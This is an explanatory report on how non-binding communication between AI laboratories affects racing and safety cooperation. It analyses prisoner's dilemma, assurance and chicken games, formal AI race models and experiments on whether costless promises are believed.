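# How non-binding communication between AI laboratories affects racing and cooperation on safety

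## The race between AI laboratories as a game between groups

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These companies, known in the field as laboratories, also communicate with one another. Their researchers meet, their chief executives give interviews that rivals read, and the companies occasionally make public promises about what they will or won't do. The question is whether this communication, much of which is non-binding, can still change how willing the laboratories are to race, and if so, how.

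*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the advance of AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that the heads of other American AI firms voiced support. The obstacle, according to the paper, is that a firm may expect its rivals to keep going at full speed while it holds back. The rival could try to reassure the firm by announcing that it will slow down too, but it could make that announcement and still press ahead.

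Racing here means developing faster at the expense of safety. Being careful means spending more time and money on safety, by testing systems for longer, delaying releases and sometimes abandoning a project. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, weigh these costs against the rewards of coming first, which can include a larger share of the market, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can copy the front-runner's research, in which case companies have less reason to race. Where coming first is an advantage, companies may face a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off if all were careful, but each believes that racing is in its own interest.

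### Talk that binds nobody

Non-binding communication, which economists call "cheap talk", consists of messages that nobody enforces and that do not change any player's payoffs, including the sender's. A payoff is how good an outcome is for a player, whether in profit, safety or anything else the player cares about.

Non-binding messages have no direct effect on payoffs, but they can affect payoffs through the way people respond to them. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this point in *Cheap Talk*, where they reject two opposite views held by economists. Some doubt that anyone has an incentive to tell the truth when talk doesn't directly affect payoffs, while others assume that players who can talk will settle on a good outcome. For example, if a laboratory tells a competitor that it will hold back its next model for six months, the message doesn't directly change either laboratory's payoff,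 but it can change both if the competitor responds by delaying its own model.

Laboratories can communicate in several ways. In a private conversation, such as one between two chief executives, only the participants know what anyone said. A public statement of intent also reaches employees, investors and governments, but the laboratory can change its plan without breaking its word. A pledge adds a promise, as when OpenAI made a legally unenforceable pledge in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to the goal first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and assist it instead.

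*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members can privately reassure one another before choosing between peace and conflict. In the model, private reassurance makes conflict less likely to start. If messages can leak, they can leave a public record that locks in peace when a reassurance visibly worked, or distrust when it visibly failed. Sending a message reduces the sender's payoff, so these messages are not cheap talk in the strict sense, but the effect of a public record probably carries over to cheap talk.

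Unlike talk, contracts and laws change the payoffs. A company that races after signing a contract to be careful may have to pay damages, and one that breaks a law may face a fine. But competitors cannot always replace talk with a contract. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from colluding against their customers, as in price fixing, and an agreement among rivals to slow down could raise the same suspicion. The distinction between talk and binding commitments is also less clear in practice than in the definition, because a pledge changes the payoffs too if customers or employees would leave a company that broke it.

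### Three games

Game theory describes situations in which the result for each side depends on what both sides choose. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose once between racing and being careful. The table shows what each of the four possible outcomes is worth to A. The values for B are the same with the roles exchanged. The figures are invented, and their order matters most.

| Game | Both careful | A races, B is careful | A is careful, B races | Both race |
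|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Chicken game | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to race or be careful. If B is careful, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful.

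In that row, each side has two separate motives to race. Greed is the motive to score more by racing against a careful rival, and here it is worth one point (5 against 4). Fear is the motive to avoid the worst outcome, being careful while the rival races, and it is worth two points (2 against 0).

Changing the 5 to a 3 produces the assurance game, which many authors call the stag hunt. Racing against a careful rival now earns a point less than being careful too, so greed is no longer a reason to race. Fear is as strong a reason as before, because a laboratory that is careful alone still gets 0. The game has two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices from which neither laboratory gains by changing its choice alone. In the first both are careful, and in the second both race. The first is better for everyone, but a laboratory that expects its rival to race will race as well.

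In the chicken game, greed is present again but fear is not. A laboratory does better to race if its rival holds back (5 against 4), but to hold back if its rival races (1 against 0), since mutual racing is the worst outcome for both. Each laboratory therefore wants the other to hold back while it races. *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, an experimental study of such confrontations, gives military conflicts and industrial disputes as examples, where the worst outcome is war or a strike.

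In all three games, the laboratories have a reason to communicate, because mutual care yields the highest combined payoff. It yields 8 points in total, compared with 5, 3 and 6 points in the respective games when only one laboratory races, and at most 4 when both race.

*Cooperating Through Leaders* (Levine, Modica and Rustichini, 2022) relates the games more compactly by rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual fighting 0. The games then differ only in λ, the payoff from fighting a cooperative opponent, and ξ, the payoff from cooperating with an opponent who fights. Greed is present when λ is above 1, and fear when ξ is below 0. On this scale, the prisoner's dilemma in the table has λ = 1.5 and ξ = −1, the assurance game has λ = 0.5 and ξ = −1, and the chicken game has λ = 1.25 and ξ = 0.25. When λ is below 1 and ξ is above 0, there is neither greed nor fear,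 and each side is careful of its own accord. The paper calls this case mutual interest.

The sizes of the two motives, fear and greed, seem to matter as well as their presence. In *Cooperation in PD Games*, Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) had people play four one-off prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and the values linked to fear and greed helped to predict who cooperated. Under standard theory, these differences in payoffs should not matter, because racing is the better choice in every prisoner's dilemma.

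The distinction matters for communication because reassurance addresses only one motive for racing, which is fear. A laboratory that races purely out of fear would stop if it believed its rival would be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same belief gives it no reason to stop. In chicken-type games, greater trust that the other side will cooperate weakens a laboratory's own incentive to cooperate, as Askell and colleagues observe in their notes.

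### Which game the laboratories are in

Nobody has measured these payoffs for real laboratories, and authors assume different values. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios based on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that view, the same two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma when they decide how fast to train a model and in a stag hunt when they decide whether to adopt a testing standard.

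Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write about states racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, in which a state gets 3 if both take care, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only the other races and 2 if both race. They then argue that catastrophic risks make mutual racing worse, and cut its payoff from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. This equals the payoff for mutual care, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

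That slightly overstates the argument. In the revised table, racing still beats care against a rival who races (1 against 0) and ties with it against a careful rival. This removes greed, the motive to race against a careful rival, but not fear, the motive to race in case the rival does. The game is therefore a borderline assurance game. The table leaves out the possibility that catastrophe would be worse than a rival's victory. If it were worse, the fear motive would disappear too.

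Fudenberg and Koh find a similar dependence on risk in a fuller model. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development between zero and a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at its own slower pace. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as capability moves further past the threshold. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the danger is high, only pacing is.

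The middle case resembles the assurance game. Communication would probably matter most here because the firms could settle into either pattern, but this is an interpretation, since the firms in the model exchange no messages. When danger is high, the game does not become chicken, because a firm that races alone exposes itself as well as its rival to disaster, which reduces the payoff from racing alone along with the other payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms care only about profit. Firms that also cared about public harm would find pacing easier to sustain.

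Laboratories compete with the same rivals on every new model, and a company that races today may face retaliation later. A payoff table for a single choice leaves this out. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, so one-off games are likely to make cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and with a promise as vague as "responsible development" it may be unclear what would count as breaking it.

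### A laboratory is not one player

So far this report has treated each laboratory as a single decision-maker with a single set of payoffs. Real laboratories contain researchers, managers, directors and investors who want partly different things. An investor may care mostly about returns, a chief executive about being first, and a safety researcher about whether the next model is fit to release. Askell and colleagues likewise describe companies as "run by, invested in, and composed of humans" who care about what their products do to other people. They still assume profit-seeking companies, as a kind of worst case, but warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

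Goren and Bornstein, psychologists who study conflict, point out in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation* that two-person games of superpower confrontations or labour disputes assume that all members of a group have identical preferences. They instead use a team game, in which two groups compete and each member decides individually whether to contribute to the group's effort. Members who contribute give something up, but everyone in the group benefits from beating the other group, including those who did nothing. Every member is therefore tempted to leave the work to colleagues.

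The best-known version is the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, which the psychologist Gary Bornstein set out in 1992. In an example with made-up numbers, two teams have three members each, and every member has 5 points to keep or contribute. Each member then receives 9 points, plus 3 for every contributor on their own team, minus 3 for every contributor on the other team. A member who contributes gives up 5 points and gets back only 3, so each individual does better by keeping the points, whatever anyone else does. But if all three members contribute, each gains 9 points for the 5 given up, so the team does better, whatever the other team does. If both teams do this, the contributions cancel out and everyone finishes with 9 points, instead of the 14 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

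The game contains one dilemma inside each team and another between the teams. A member who withholds effort lets down the team but also makes the conflict milder. In a laboratory, a researcher might contribute by working extra hours on a rushed model, or a manager by letting a safety test slip. *Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) describes the general problem as a clash between what is rational for the individual, for the group and for everyone together.

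Team games also exist for the other two rows of the table. *The Effects of Within-Group Communication on Group Decision and Individual Choice* (Bornstein, Mingelgrin and Rutte, 1996) introduced assurance and chicken games between teams of three. *Between-Group Communication and Conflict Resolution in Assurance and Chicken Games* (Bornstein and Gilula, 2003) used these two games to distinguish groups that compete purely out of fear from groups that compete purely out of greed.

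The game fits laboratories only loosely in one respect. A company has less trouble getting people to contribute than a team of volunteers has, because it pays its employees and its managers can give orders. Some models come closer to a company's structure. *Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma with Intragroup Power Dynamics* extends the game to groups whose members hold unequal power, and in the model by Levine and colleagues, leaders propose a course of action and their followers punish them if it disappoints. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1994), in *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, examine a tendency for relations between groups to be more competitive than relations between individuals, which is a reason not to rely on experiments with pairs of individuals instead.

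No experiment has randomised communication between real AI laboratories, because there are too few of them and researchers could not control which chief executives speak to each other. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from people playing games for small sums. Goren and Bornstein, for example, recruited 120 undergraduates at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who played 60 rounds in teams of three and earned about nine dollars each on average. An experiment like this can show that talk changes behaviour under known payoffs, but not which payoffs a laboratory faces.

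Researchers who design games to resemble an AI race also settle by assumption whether the players face a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 points each in a round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one, so there is no dilemma within a single round. The dilemma appears only over the whole game. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, reduced by the risk of disaster that they build up, and once that risk passes about 13 per cent they can expect less than the safe pair.

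## How a laboratory's choice depends on what it believes about its rivals

A non-binding message does not change the payoffs, so it can affect a laboratory's choice only by changing its beliefs about its rivals. These beliefs can be about a rival's intentions (how much care it will take) or its capabilities (how far along it is). Economists and political scientists have written several mathematical models of AI races, which differ in how much a laboratory's best choice depends on such beliefs.

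### The original model of the race

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Emery, Park and Trager's *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the model for two teams, and this section uses its notation.

Each team has a capability x, which is how well it would perform if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which lowers its performance to x − s. The team with the higher performance wins, however small the difference. The winner's technology works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both teams.

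A team gets 1 if it wins and nothing goes wrong, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins and nothing goes wrong. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Team i's expected payoff against team j is therefore

u = s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − e) × s_j × P(j wins).

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same set-up and suggests that enmity between firms may be well below 1, because a disaster might threaten the wider economy, which the losing firm cares about.

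Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore raise s until overtaking becomes worthwhile, at s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e, with a ceiling of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.5 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one who is ahead by 0.1 accepts a 90 per cent chance.

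If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), so more capable teams are more careful. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose μ/(2e). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities.

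The model's best-known result is that teams can become more dangerous when they learn about each other. A team that knows it is strong can usually be careful without much risk of losing. If it finds out that its rival is almost as strong, it is under pressure to cut safety, because even the smallest cut might decide the race. The result holds only when enmity and the spread of capabilities are both fairly large. It matters for communication because it is natural for laboratories to tell each other how far they have got.

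### When care is a dilemma at all

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting corners is always bad for the two teams taken together. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, drop that assumption and examine when safety is a dilemma. In their race, an unsafe developer moves, say, 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its own gains.

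In a simplified version with two laboratories, the prize is worth 100 if a safe project wins it and 150 if an unsafe one does, because the unsafe project finishes sooner. If both laboratories are safe, they share the prize and expect 50 each. If both are unsafe, each expects 75 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. If only one is unsafe, it expects 150 multiplied by the same chance, and the safe laboratory gets nothing.

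If the chance of a setback is 20 per cent, two unsafe laboratories expect 60 each, more than the 50 each they would get if both were safe. There is no dilemma, and persuading both to slow down would leave them worse off, though others might not be, since the setback in this model falls only on the developer. At 50 per cent, two unsafe laboratories expect only 37.5 each, but a laboratory that races alone expects 75, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 per cent, racing alone yields 45, less than the 50 from mutual safety, so the game is an assurance game.

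The changes come at setback probabilities of 33 and 67 per cent. Even above 67 per cent, laboratories may not be careful, because a careful one still gets nothing if its rival races. A laboratory that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or be careful should race until the setback probability reaches 78 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent, it would be careful if it were confident that its rival would be too.

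### How much trust a careful choice needs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the role of belief easier to calculate. Its players are two countries, thought of as the United States and China, but the mathematics does not depend on that.

Each side chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme. The side that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the side on the baseline programme still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either side accelerates, both lose c because of the danger this creates. With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, one side's expected payoffs are as follows.

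| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 60 | 40 − c |
| Race | 80 − c | 60 − c |

Racing against a careful rival raises the expected prize by 20 and lowers the payoff by c. In general, the gain in expected prize is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a coordination game if the gain is less than c. The previous section called this coordination game an assurance game.

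A threshold for trust follows from the same payoffs. Suppose a laboratory thinks its rival will be careful with probability q. Comparing the two rows of the table, being careful is the better choice if

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

If the laboratory rates the danger at 30, it has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will cooperate. If it rates the danger at 100, it has to be only more than 20 per cent sure. If it rates the danger at 10, the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach, so no amount of trust is enough. The same message could therefore be decisive among laboratories that think the danger is large but have no effect among those that think it is small.

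In this model, though, fear that a rival will race is always a reason to race. Against a racing rival, racing is better by 20 points however large c is, because one racer is enough to impose the full loss on both laboratories. Abraham and colleagues list this last assumption among those they would like to relax. If a second racer added more than 20 points to the loss, the best reply to a racing rival would be to hold back, and a laboratory that announced it was going to race might frighten its rival into doing so.

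They also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it doesn't arrive, and the sides then collect interim returns, which are C for each when both are careful and F for one that races alone. Mutual care can last, even if neither side reacts to what the other did before, when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With the values above and c = 10, if the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, care has to yield about 1.1 points more per round than racing alone. At 50 per cent, it has to yield 10 points more. So where the first-mover prize outweighs the danger, cooperation gets harder as the sides come to think AGI is close. If each side can see what the other is doing and can punish a defection by racing from then on, the interim returns from lasting mutual care also favour cooperation.

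### Racing towards a catastrophe that would hit the firm anyway

In these small games, a laboratory that expects its rival to race will race too, to protect its share of the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it.

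A firm can expect to lose by racing and still race, because it expects to lose more by staying out. For example, with invented numbers, three evenly matched firms could compete for a prize of 60 and risk a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. Two of them are already racing, which creates a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the third loses 30 on average if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 40 per cent and its average loss from catastrophe rises to 40. But it also has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 12 on average. Its expected loss is therefore 28 if it races and 30 if it stays out, so it races. Even if it were certain to win the race, it would still expect to lose 4 because of the risk of catastrophe.

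When asked why firms would still race in such a situation, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing," according to a summary of the paper from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work. The summary adds that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while building the technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, of when to invest under uncertainty, and finds a similar situation in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible despite projected losses.

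A firm in this position races because of what it believes about the others, so talk might slow the race if it changed those beliefs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. With less speed to match, a rival gives up less by moving resources into safety. But the rivals slow down because they are sure the first firm will be slow, and the model does not explain how an announcement could make them sure.

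It is also uncertain how much rivals would slow down if one laboratory did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that choose what share of their computing power to spend on making systems more capable. In the baseline, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down by less than they would under the rule, and the risk falls by less. Their response depends on how the prize is divided, and in some versions of the model it may not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint.

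Gan attributes most of the pressure to the contest for the prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, which is not quite the same as probability, by 8.3 percentage points. If the laboratories cared only about getting their profits sooner and about their own share of the danger, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough to make them wait. In the model, they need a much larger reduction because speed also improves their odds of winning. These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose the racing speed he assumed.

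Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the middle range of danger, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, they consider a firm with a small lead that is exactly as advanced as safety research allows. It can race at once, or slow to the pace of safety research and let its rival catch up. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the firm's current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing after catching up, so the firm would rather race. If the rival also paces once the firms are level, slowing down is worth about 0.370 under the model's payoffs, so the firm would rather slow down.

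On these figures, the leader should slow down if it puts the chance of such a response above roughly one in six. This threshold is low because the leader loses little by trying. It gives up a small lead, gets a safe period while the rival catches up, and can start racing again if the rival does not reciprocate. The threshold would be higher for a leader that could not see what its rival was doing or could not get back up to speed quickly.

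### Telling a rival how capable one is

Emery and colleagues argue that Armstrong and colleagues' result, which seems to support secrecy about capabilities, depends on two extreme assumptions: that the slightest advantage in performance decides the race, and that only the winner's technology can do harm. A later version of Emery and colleagues' work appeared in 2024 as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

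They replace the certain victory with a probability. If the teams perform at k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m k₁) / (exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. A team that performs better by 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and always if m is infinite, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues studied. They then compare the same three states of knowledge: no information, private information about one's own capability, and public information about everyone's.

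Public information has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader. Teams that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In a very decisive race, the damage from close contests outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, as in the original model. As the race becomes noisier, cutting corners improves a team's chances less, and teams that know they are far apart raise their safety quickly. Teams with only private information raise theirs more slowly, because they never learn that one of them has almost no chance of winning.

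In the case that Emery and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information makes the race more dangerous than private information does when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. When m is about 6, a laboratory with a performance advantage of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Having no information is never more dangerous than either, but it is the least realistic condition because a laboratory usually has some idea of how well it is doing.

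The two papers agree more than this suggests. Armstrong and colleagues' result is the extreme case of the more general model, and even there openness can reduce the risk if the teams are less hostile. With capabilities spread between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5, the earlier formulas give a risk of 56 per cent under private information and 42 per cent under public information. A leader can be more careful when it knows that the laggard would rather lose safely than take dangerous risks to win. Openness is therefore most likely to make a race safer when enmity is moderate, luck matters a lot, and the laboratories are not evenly matched.

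It is hard to say whether today's race is decisive. Emery and colleagues suggest that it would be if adding computing power to known methods is enough to produce advanced AI, and that it would be less so if researchers still have to find the right approach among many. They conclude that teams in a decisive race reduce risk by hiding how well they perform. A laboratory that followed this advice would stop publishing test results exactly when it was level with its rivals, and the rivals might infer from its silence that they were level.

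Relaxing the other assumption, so that the loser's system can also cause a disaster, raises the risk under all three states of knowledge. The risk increases as the loser's share of it grows from zero to a half, because each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions, and laggards, who cut corners more, contribute more of the danger.

None of these comparisons quite covers communication, because the teams are simply given true information. A laboratory that chooses what to tell its rivals might exaggerate its progress to discourage them, or understate it so that they relax. Emery and colleagues leave the choice to disclose for later work.

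In a race that continues over time, a laboratory that reports its progress also shows whether it has kept to a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system internally and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. At intermediate levels of danger, laboratories can keep to a slower pace only if the delay is short enough. With a long delay, a laboratory can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't reverse by racing later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that laboratories could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the laboratory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose once, so they have no pace to monitor and no later round in which to respond.

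Faster news about a rival doesn't always make firms more willing to stop racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can each stop for good and that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the news travels very slowly, racing forever is an equilibrium, since a firm that stops may wait a long time for its rival to follow. If the news travels fast, a firm is tempted to keep racing until it has seen the other stop. For some levels of trust between the firms, speeding up the news first eliminates an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and the firms become willing to stop one after the other only when the news is much faster.

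Gan considers a more drastic form of disclosure, in which every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately. None could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He adds that real releases come late and leave things out. A laboratory that publishes its test scores tells its rivals where it stands, which Armstrong and colleagues warn about, but doesn't give them the means to catch up.

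### Where a message about intentions can help

A message such as "we will slow down if you do" is most useful where racing and care are both equilibria, because it can move the laboratories from one to the other. Both are equilibria in Abraham and colleagues' model when the danger outweighs the gain from racing alone, in Han and colleagues' race at high risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. How far the message has to shift a laboratory's belief varies from about one in six to two-thirds in the examples above.

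In the prisoner's dilemma versions of the same models, the message has no effect even if the rival believes it. If the laboratories interact repeatedly and can see each other's conduct, a message might still help them agree on what counts as racing and how they will respond to it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a believed promise can harm the team that makes it. Suppose two teams are at full enmity with a gap of 0.2 between them. The leader chooses safety of 0.2, which leaves the laggard no chance of winning without a disaster. If the leader instead promised safety of 0.6 and kept its promise, a laggard that believed it could choose safety just under 0.4 and have almost a 40 per cent chance of winning without a disaster. The public version of the game has only one equilibrium, so talk cannot move the teams to a better one and could help only by reducing enmity. A laboratory's enmity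 may rest partly on beliefs about what its rival would do with the technology, and if conversation halved that enmity, the leader's safety would double.

*Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever happens, and each firm is unsure whether it faces such a rival or a reasonable one. In one numerical example, where news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas imply that firms always race to disaster if they put the chance of a reasonable rival below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. These thresholds are low because the example makes the extreme assumptions that racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average and that a firm that stops safely keeps its profits for much longer. Below the 9 per cent threshold, agreeing on a date for stopping would not help,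 because each firm would rather wait and see whether the other kept to it. A message would first have to persuade the firm that its rival was the kind that stops.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is the hardest to classify. Firms in it slow down when they expect a rival to be slow, so a firm that announced it would be careful would slow its rivals if they believed it. But a firm gains when its rivals slow down whether or not it slows down itself, because its chance of winning rises and the danger from the others falls. A firm that intends to race therefore has an incentive to make the same announcement as a firm that intends to be careful.

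## When a costless message can be believed

A laboratory that intends to race may also promise to be careful, so a rival that hears such a promise has to decide whether it is informative and whether it would benefit from acting on it. The answers differ between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game.

### A promise in the prisoner's dilemma

With the payoffs given earlier, laboratory A does better in the prisoner's dilemma by racing, whatever laboratory B does, so A has no reason to be careful even if it believes B's promise to do the same. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if a sender who expects to be believed does best by doing what it said. B's promise fails this test, because if A is careful, B gets 5 by racing and only 4 by keeping its word.

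Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play such a game in changing pairs for ten rounds. In each pair, one student first sent the other a written note naming his or her intended move. Of the 90 notes, 71 promised cooperation. The senders kept 7 of these promises, and both students cooperated in only 2 of the 90 pairings.

People don't always behave like this. Farrell and Rabin mention studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes acted as though they preferred to cooperate if the other person did, perhaps because they would feel guilty otherwise. For such people the game is an assurance game, even though the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

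### The two-thirds threshold and Aumann's objection

In the assurance game, mutual care is worth 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and being careful alone 0. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Care is at least as good as racing when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3.

If A thinks B is equally likely to race or be careful, being careful is worth 2 to A and racing is worth 2.5, so A races. If a message from B raised p, the probability A assigns to B being careful, to 0.8, being careful would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A would be careful.

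How much the message should raise p depends on how often B would send it while intending to race. Suppose A starts at even odds, and B always promises care when it means to be careful. If B also promises care half the time when it means to race, a promise is twice as likely to come from a careful B as from a racing one, and p rises to exactly two-thirds. If B makes false promises more often than that, A should ignore them and race.

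The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a player in B's position would always make the promise. With these payoffs, a laboratory that plans to race gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival races. So it wants its rival to be careful, just as a careful laboratory does, and will send whatever message is most likely to make its rival careful. Since both kinds of laboratory send the same message, A learns nothing from it and p stays at one half.

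Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of this objection but suspect that talk would help a good deal anyway. The promise is self-committing in this game, because a laboratory that expects its rival to trust it gets 4 by being careful and 3 by racing. But the promise is not self-signalling, their term for a message that the sender wants the receiver to believe only when it is true.

Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether a player decides what to do before or after sending its message. A laboratory that has already decided to race has the motive to mislead that Aumann describes. A laboratory that hasn't decided yet can promise to take care, expect its rival to believe the promise, and then find that taking care is the best choice for itself too.

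Farrell and Rabin also compare the problem to collusion between two firms that could both profit by cutting output. Each wants the other to cut, whatever it plans to do itself, so an invitation to collude should be as empty as the promise in Aumann's example. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk helps them collude. Farrell and Rabin add that the invitation would be self-signalling if retaliation left a cheat worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A laboratory that expected retaliation that severe would have no reason to make a false promise.

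### Two experiments on Aumann's objection

Charness tested the objection with three versions of the assurance game. In the least risky version, each player earned 90 if both were careful and 70 if both raced, while a player earned 80 for racing alone and 50 for being careful alone. This again gives a threshold of two-thirds. The other versions paid less for being careful alone, which raised the threshold to five-sixths and seven-eighths.

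Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran a similar test with students in Manchester. The two players in each pair announced their intentions at the same time, by computer. In one game, a player who raced earned more if the other was careful, as Aumann's objection requires. In the other game, a player who raced earned the same whatever the other did, so had no reason to mislead them.

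The table shows how often both players chose the careful option.

| Experiment | Trust needed | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, mildest version | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| Charness, middle version | 83% | 13% | 88% |
| Charness, harshest version | 88% | 17% | 86% |
| Clark and colleagues, reason to mislead | 88% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to mislead | 80% | 2% | 70% |

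The objection failed in Barcelona. Senders promised care 95 per cent of the time and kept the promise 94 per cent of the time. That rate of keeping promises is above all three thresholds, so receivers were right to trust them. In Manchester, players who had a reason to mislead kept their word only 45 per cent of the time, and their partners were right to be wary. Messages there also persuaded some players to be careful without persuading their partners, which is the worst outcome for the player who trusted. The proportion of pairs in which one player was careful and the other raced rose from 27 to 47 per cent.

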